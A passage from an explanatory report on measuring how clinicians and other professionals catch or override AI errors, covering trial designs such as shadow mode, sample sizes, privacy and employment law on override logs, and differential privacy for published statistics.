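Treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care, because the raters saw only the records, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

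Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have them. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### What the unseen alerts revealed

Penda's main measure of how clinicians responded was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. By the end of the study, this was about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and about 40% among those who didn't, so seeing the alerts lowered it by about 20 percentage points. The 20% figure alone would suggest a larger effect, because it doesn't show how many visits would have ended without a red alert anyway.

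The groups hardly differed in the first month. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often not acting on them. Managers then began to coach clinicians and show them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the gap between the groups widened. The later results therefore reflect both the software and the management campaign. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, but the evidence for that increase is only suggestive (p ≈ 0.07), and Penda had also made the software faster between the two periods.

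That slowness had not appeared in testing, but once many clinicians used the tool at the same time, responses took so long that the advice often arrived too late. Penda also found that some clinicians wrote up a visit only after sending the patient to collect medicine, when an alert could no longer easily change the prescription. In addition, the software recommended tests that the clinics did not have. An experiment with prepared cases would probably not have exposed any of these problems.

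The records still had gaps. An infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the system did not yet display red alerts reliably or record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

Shadow mode also raises an ethical difficulty. In the group without alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after the hidden software had flagged that the patient needed closer examination. Withholding an unproven tool is normal in a trial, but here the organisation held a specific warning that no clinician could see. An organisation could decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to show to clinicians, though this would make the comparison less complete.

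A later trial at Penda tested whether the tool helps patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

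Six family doctors on an expert panel assessed 1,000 red alerts from this trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so these figures may be closer to what an ordinary rollout would produce. But the tool was off in the control group, so there is no record of how often clinicians would have done what it advised without seeing the advice.

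### When the professional checks the AI

Penda's figures are weak evidence of how well clinicians would catch an AI's errors, because at Penda the AI checks the clinician's work rather than the other way round. A clinician who ignores a good alert fails to correct their own mistake, not one made by the AI. Responding to a red pop-up is also much easier than noticing an error that nothing has flagged.

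The design carries over much better. Suppose an AI drafts treatment plans and 5% of them are wrong. Half of the clinicians see the drafts, while the others write their own plans and the software stores the AI's drafts without displaying them.

| | Draft unseen | Draft shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician avoids the error when the draft is wrong | 90% | 70% |
| Clinician reaches the right plan when the draft is correct | 60% | 85% |

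The catch rate is 70%, but the unseen drafts show that clinicians working alone would have avoided 90% of these errors. Showing the draft therefore caused a mistake in 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Per 1,000 patients, that is 10 extra errors, against about 238 extra correct plans where the draft was right. Whether showing the draft is worthwhile depends on how serious the 10 errors are.

This comparison requires a professional who can do the whole task alone. It works less well for a coding agent, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the agent runs unseen and can't execute its commands, it soon has no realistic results to respond to. Planting an error, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, is more practical for coding agents.

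### First reactions and settled habits

The radiologists and recruiters in the experiments had little time to get used to their AI, so their behaviour may be a first reaction. In the American hospitals, radiologists rejected far fewer of the detector's flags after the first year, so experiments in the first week and the third year could have led to opposite conclusions about whether radiologists trust the AI too little.

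To separate a first reaction from a habit, researchers need newcomers to compare with long-standing users at the same time. In this invented example, the figures are the share of correct decisions:

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% | 72% |
| Got the AI this month | 76% | 80% |
| Has had the AI since month 1 | 76% | 75% |

In the log, long-standing users drop only one point, from 76% to 75%. But by month 6 the AI gives newcomers a benefit of eight points and long-standing users a benefit of only three. Wang and Baiocchi call the +8 the immediate effect, the difference of −5 the habituation effect and the +3 the overall effect. The immediate effect was only +6 in month 1, so something else, such as a change in case mix, has made the AI more useful to a new user. Without newcomers for comparison, that gain would have hidden part of the loss from habituation.

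Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that provides all these comparisons. Some people always have the AI and some never do, while others gain or lose it at successive dates. The work of those who lose it shows whether their unaided skill has changed. With monthly steps over a year, there are 24 different schedules, so the trial needs at least 24 people, and many more for a precise answer.

Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the AI. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimate of the overall effect if people's behaviour depends on past exposure. Someone who sees the AI on half of their cases develops a weaker habit than someone who always sees it, and may carry that habit into the cases without the AI.

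At Penda, everyone with alerts started at the same time, so there were no newcomers to compare them with, but there is some evidence that they learned. The share of visits in which the software's first response to any section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red response. Hiding the alerts again from a few randomly chosen clinicians, and having doctors examine the patients independently, would show whether the clinicians had become better at their work.

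### How many decisions it takes to observe 100 errors

A team that wants to measure the catch rate in a log needs enough AI errors to study. With 100 errors and a catch rate of 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The expected number of decisions needed is 100 divided by the error rate:

| | Error rate 5% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for an average of 100 errors | 2,000 | 100,000 |
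| Decisions to be 95% sure of at least 100 errors | about 2,340 | about 117,000 |
| Decisions per version to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% | about 5,800 | about 290,000 |

The last row assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall, which requires about 290 errors with each version. All these figures treat decisions as independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients.

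Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so they would reach 100,000 in three months. The American hospitals recorded 62,915 scans in the five years after their rollout began. At an error rate of 0.1%, those scans would include only about 63 errors, and the 5,184 decisions in Dell'Acqua's main analysis would include about five.

An expert also has to find the errors in field records. At five minutes per case, checking 100,000 cases takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A laboratory can avoid this by planting 100 errors among 2,000 cases, but its participants then see one error in every 20 cases instead of one in every 1,000. The blood-cell experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the catch rate in the laboratory would probably be higher than the rate in the field.

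## Privacy, employment law and access to logs

Collecting 100,000 real decisions means collecting records about patients, families or defendants. The same records show how each professional worked, including who was slow, who overrode the AI and who was wrong, so a study can expose staff even if it hides every patient's name.

### How the studies protected people

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues needed to identify radiologists to join the data in the clot-detector study. They matched names from the hospital's records and the vendor's log to a public US registry of healthcare providers, looking first for exact matches and then for similar spellings, and using a language model for the harder cases. This reduced 889 combinations of names and identifiers to 843 people. A wrong match would hardly change an average, but it could harm a radiologist if someone used the linked file to judge individuals.

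Yale University's ethics board approved the study, and the paper names neither the hospitals nor the radiologists. Deleting the names from the linked file would not make it anonymous. Only about 57 of the 187 radiologists who signed reports after the rollout were women, so a colleague who knew a woman's hospital and graduation year could often identify her row. The paper mostly avoids this problem by publishing averages for broad groups.

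Hua released the developer dataset with salted hashes in place of account names, project names and links. A hash turns a name into a code that is hard to reverse, but the same name always gives the same code, so someone could hash every account name on GitHub and look for matches. Adding an extra string, called a salt, to the calculation prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. But the original pull requests are still public, so if a dataset includes the exact second a developer opened each one, anyone can search GitHub for that time and find the author. Giving only the day would make this much harder, and the day is precise enough for Hua's main regression.

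Angelova and colleagues did not name the city they studied, and He and colleagues did not name the software company. Withholding names protects staff and probably makes organisations more willing to take part. But outsiders then can't check whether a policy change or a software update coincided with a result.

For its report on agent autonomy, Anthropic did not let its researchers read users' sessions. They worked from an AI model's summaries and classifications instead. This protects users well, but nobody can check a classification by reading the session. Classification errors matter most for rare events. Suppose 60 of every 100,000 sessions involve serious harm, and the model detects 54 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. It would flag about 154 sessions, nearly two-thirds of them harmless. If a new default then cut the number of seriously harmful sessions by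 a third, the number flagged would fall by only 12%. Researchers could measure the model's error rates on sessions whose users had agreed to let humans read them, though those users may do less sensitive work than others.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act will oblige many organisations to keep logs, but these duties have not started yet. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them:

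| New date | High-risk systems affected |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as some AI for recruitment, managing staff, policing and the courts |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices |

Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, a deadline the new regulation left unchanged. Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital that buys a clot detector in 2027 might therefore never have to keep the detector's logs under the Act, although regular software updates could eventually count as a significant design change.

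Once the duties apply, companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs they control (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Organisations that use the systems must also keep the logs they control, for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise (the European Commission's *Article 26*). They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

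An organisation could meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements and still be unable to calculate how often professionals override its AI system. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It explicitly requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not mention overrides, and the professional's final decision is often recorded in a different system, such as a patient's medical record.

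The European Union's regulation also allows organisations that use AI, not just those that build high-risk systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A child-welfare agency could use this exception to test whether its staff miss more of the AI's errors for some ethnic groups than for others.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Until the AI Act's duties begin, the main EU-wide limits on logging what staff do come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate business interest. It may collect only the data it needs for its purpose and keep them only as long as that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a valid basis at work, because employees can't easily refuse their employer.

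On 27 December 2023, the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million over its monitoring of warehouse workers. The workers carry scanners that record every item they store or pack, and the company turned these records into measures of quality, productivity and inactivity. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the authority considered three of these measures unlawful. It also found that keeping all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days was excessive, because supervisors could manage with real-time data and, for example, weekly totals for each worker. The authority thought that such close monitoring put staff under continuous pressure.

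Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court ruled that the three measures were lawful but the 31-day storage was not, and cut the fine to €15 million (ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026)). The trade news site PPC Land gives the court's reasons:

| Measure | What triggers it | Why the court allowed it |
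|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | A worker shelves two items less than 1.25 seconds apart | It points to possible mistakes and does not impose a working speed |
| Idle time | The scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes | It ignores shorter pauses |
| Latency | The scanner is inactive just before or after a scheduled break | It covers only a limited part of the day |

The court found that Amazon had failed to show why it needed each measure for 31 days, but it did not make 31 days a general limit.

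An employer could cite this ruling to defend some checks on oversight. Flagging approvals given within half a second of a prompt resembles the 1.25-second rule, because both identify actions probably too quick to be careful. Storing everyone's response times for a month without a specific reason would be much harder to defend. But the authority's alternative, weekly totals, would make most oversight studies impossible, since a total of ten overrides doesn't show which ones were right. A separate research file may be the best solution, because the GDPR allows longer storage for research with suitable safeguards, and the Amazon case was about managing staff, not research.

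### Works councils and collective agreements

Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, which represents staff, before introducing technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. German courts apply this rule to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would normally cover an override log. The AI Act allows stronger national rules and collective agreements of this kind, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

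A works agreement can also make covert trials, such as Zalando's blocking of discounts, more acceptable. An employer and its works council could approve such trials in general terms and limit what the company may test, without announcing when each one runs.

Protection elsewhere depends partly on the type of job. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, gives people who find work through apps the right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). The directive does not help a radiologist or a warehouse packer with an ordinary employment contract.

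Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act should close such gaps. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to be conclusive, but the result is evidence against the idea that consultation must reduce those gains. European Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Act in early December 2026.

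### Health records in the United States

American health privacy law protects patients much more than it protects the professionals who treat them. Under the HIPAA privacy rule, researchers can use identifiable records without each patient's permission if an ethics or privacy board grants a waiver. They can also sign an agreement to receive a "limited data set", which has no names or record numbers but may include full dates.

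Dates are essential for studying a staggered rollout, but HIPAA's standard checklist for removing identifying details allows only the year of a scan. Three of the American sites got the clot detector in August and September 2019, so a scan labelled "2019" could come from before or after the detector arrived. The law also lets an expert certify that a more detailed dataset carries a very small risk of identifying anyone.

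The checklist covers only the identifiers of patients and their relatives, employers and household members, so a dataset can meet the standard and still include the radiologist's name next to every override. An ethics board may ask researchers to protect radiologists as well, but a hospital usually doesn't need the board's approval to analyse its own logs to manage staff.

### Linking logs to later outcomes

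The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a cautious employer may also treat that as the maximum. Researchers could then no longer study outcomes such as death within a year, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used. If a hospital deletes a January scan's log entry in July, it can't link the patient's outcome the following January to the AI's output or to whether the radiologist agreed with it.

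The hospital can avoid this by copying a few fields to a research file before it deletes the log. The file needs the AI's output, the software version, the radiologist's decision, the relevant times and a code for each person. The hospital keeps the list that connects the codes to names, which researchers never need to see. It uses the list to add the outcomes a year later and then destroys it.

Deleting old logs can also erase evidence of the change that a study is meant to explain. A researcher who arrived at the American hospitals two years after the rollout and found only six months of logs would see that radiologists rejected about 12% of flags, but not that they had once rejected about 30%.

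### How much noise privacy requires

Published totals can also reveal what an individual did. If a clinic reports 12 overrides for the whole staff, and another table shows 11 for everyone except the night doctor, the night doctor made one.

Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to published figures. Its strength depends on a number, ε. Take any two datasets that differ in a single record, D and D′. For every set S of possible results, the method must satisfy:

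P(result from D is in S) ≤ *e*^ε · P(result from D′ is in S)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the AI's error rate. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

One record changes a count by at most 1, so the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. For ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8, which is 7 percentage points on a count out of 40 cases but only 0.07 points on a count out of 4,000.

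Both situations can occur in the same log. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of 4,000 decisions. The noise hardly affects the override rate, which is based on all 4,000 decisions. The catch rate is based on only the 40 errors, so it has 7 points of noise on top of the usual sampling error, which is about 6 points if professionals catch 80% of errors.

This amount of noise hides a single decision, which may be enough to protect a patient who appears once, but not a professional who made hundreds of decisions. If *m* professionals each made *k* decisions, removing one professional could change the number of overrides by up to *k*, so the noise in that number needs a standard deviation of 2.8·*k*. Dividing by the total of *m·k* decisions gives a standard deviation of 2.8/*m* in the published rate. The noise in the rate therefore depends on the number of professionals, and collecting more decisions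 from the same people does not reduce it.

| Professionals | Number | Noise in a published rate at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | 19 | 15 points |
| Bail judges | 62 | 4.6 points |
| Allegheny County hotline workers | 76 | 3.7 points |
| American radiologists after the rollout | 187 | 1.5 points |

These figures are for staff with equal workloads, and unequal workloads would require more noise. Even 15 points of noise would easily hide the six-point drop in the Polish study. Strong protection for staff is realistic in a large hospital system or across several employers, but not in a single small clinic.

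Each extra statistic also weakens the protection. By the simplest accounting, twenty figures about the same people at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 10, which allows one record to change the probability of a given published result by a factor of up to about 22,000. Adding noise to published figures also doesn't prevent an employer that still has the exact log from using it.

### Who decides what gets published

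Organisations that keep logs usually decide who can study them, and they often have an interest in the result. Zalando staff co-wrote the pricing study, and OpenAI funded the first trial at Penda. Such studies can still include unwelcome findings. The Penda paper, for instance, described a patient's death after unheeded alerts. But outsiders don't know which studies a company ran and never released.

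Selective publication can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose many companies test a new alert design that has no effect on the catch rate, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The average published gain will be about 2.4 points (3 × √(2/π)) if they publish only improvements, and about 7 points if they publish only statistically significant improvements. Researchers can largely prevent this by registering their analysis before they open the log and signing a contract that lets them publish whatever they find.

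*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) argues that AI companies should be required to give researchers access to their usage data, because these companies hold the reliable data. The paper is about employment statistics, but its argument applies at least as strongly to oversight. For instance, nobody outside Anthropic can check how many sessions its comparison of harm in manual and auto mode covered.

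Regulators have some of the powers that researchers lack. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office can order the operators it supervises to give access to their AI systems and to preserve data. It can also appoint independent experts. But it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so academics can't simply request a copy for their own studies.

Workers can also request records themselves, because the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. Professionals could likewise request their own override records and pool them for a study. The volunteers might have more complaints about the AI than their colleagues, so their override rates might not represent the whole staff. The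 pooled records could still reveal a fault that the employer had not disclosed. This right of access may become more limited. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

### When staff know that overrides count

Workers may not know how monitoring software assesses them, and sometimes even their supervisors can't explain its conclusions, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish report on trade unions' concerns. Telling workers how their employer scores them is fairer, but it also lets them tailor their work to the score.

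Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. A professional catches 40 of them and wrongly rejects 19 correct outputs, for a total of 59 overrides. The manager then asks for no more than 30. If the professional can't tell which of the 59 were mistaken and drops about half of them at random, about 20 of the remaining 30 will catch an error. The catch rate falls from 80% to about 41%, while the drop in logged overrides makes the AI appear to have improved.

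Requiring a minimum number of overrides wouldn't help. If the manager demanded 100 and the professional added 41 at random, they would catch less than one more error on average. Scoring people on both the catch rate and the false-override rate would be fairer, but few employers know which outputs were wrong. Radiologists also have a reason to accept doubtful flags, because rejecting a correct one leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use.

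Scoring staff on their overrides can also improve their work, as coaching and ranking may have done at Penda. But if staff learn about the scoring on the day the AI arrives, researchers can't use the rollout to separate the effect of the scoring from that of the AI. An employer could measure the effect of scoring by telling randomly chosen teams about it a few months before telling the rest.

### Outside access and workers' objections

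Poor oversight harms patients, defendants and families, but employers and vendors control most of the evidence about it. This is a strong argument for giving outside researchers access to that evidence. The study of faulty risk scores in Allegheny County, for example, depended on that kind of access.

Workers have good reasons to object too. They often can't refuse the logging, and employers can later use records collected for safety to discipline them. A worker may also miss many errors because of a badly designed alert or an impossible workload rather than carelessness. These objections apply mainly to employers who score individuals, and less to researchers who receive coded records and publish results for groups.

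Keeping researchers out would not protect staff from their employer, who already has the log. A better arrangement would give researchers access and bind managers by agreement not to use the log to appraise individuals. But such a ban is hard to make absolute. If researchers found that one radiologist was missing most of the clots that the AI also missed, saying nothing would put patients at risk. The hospital and its staff would need to agree beforehand how serious a finding must be before anyone identifies the person. They could then send cases that serious to a panel of fellow radiologists, who can read the scans and judge whether the fault lies with the radiologist, the software or the workload.
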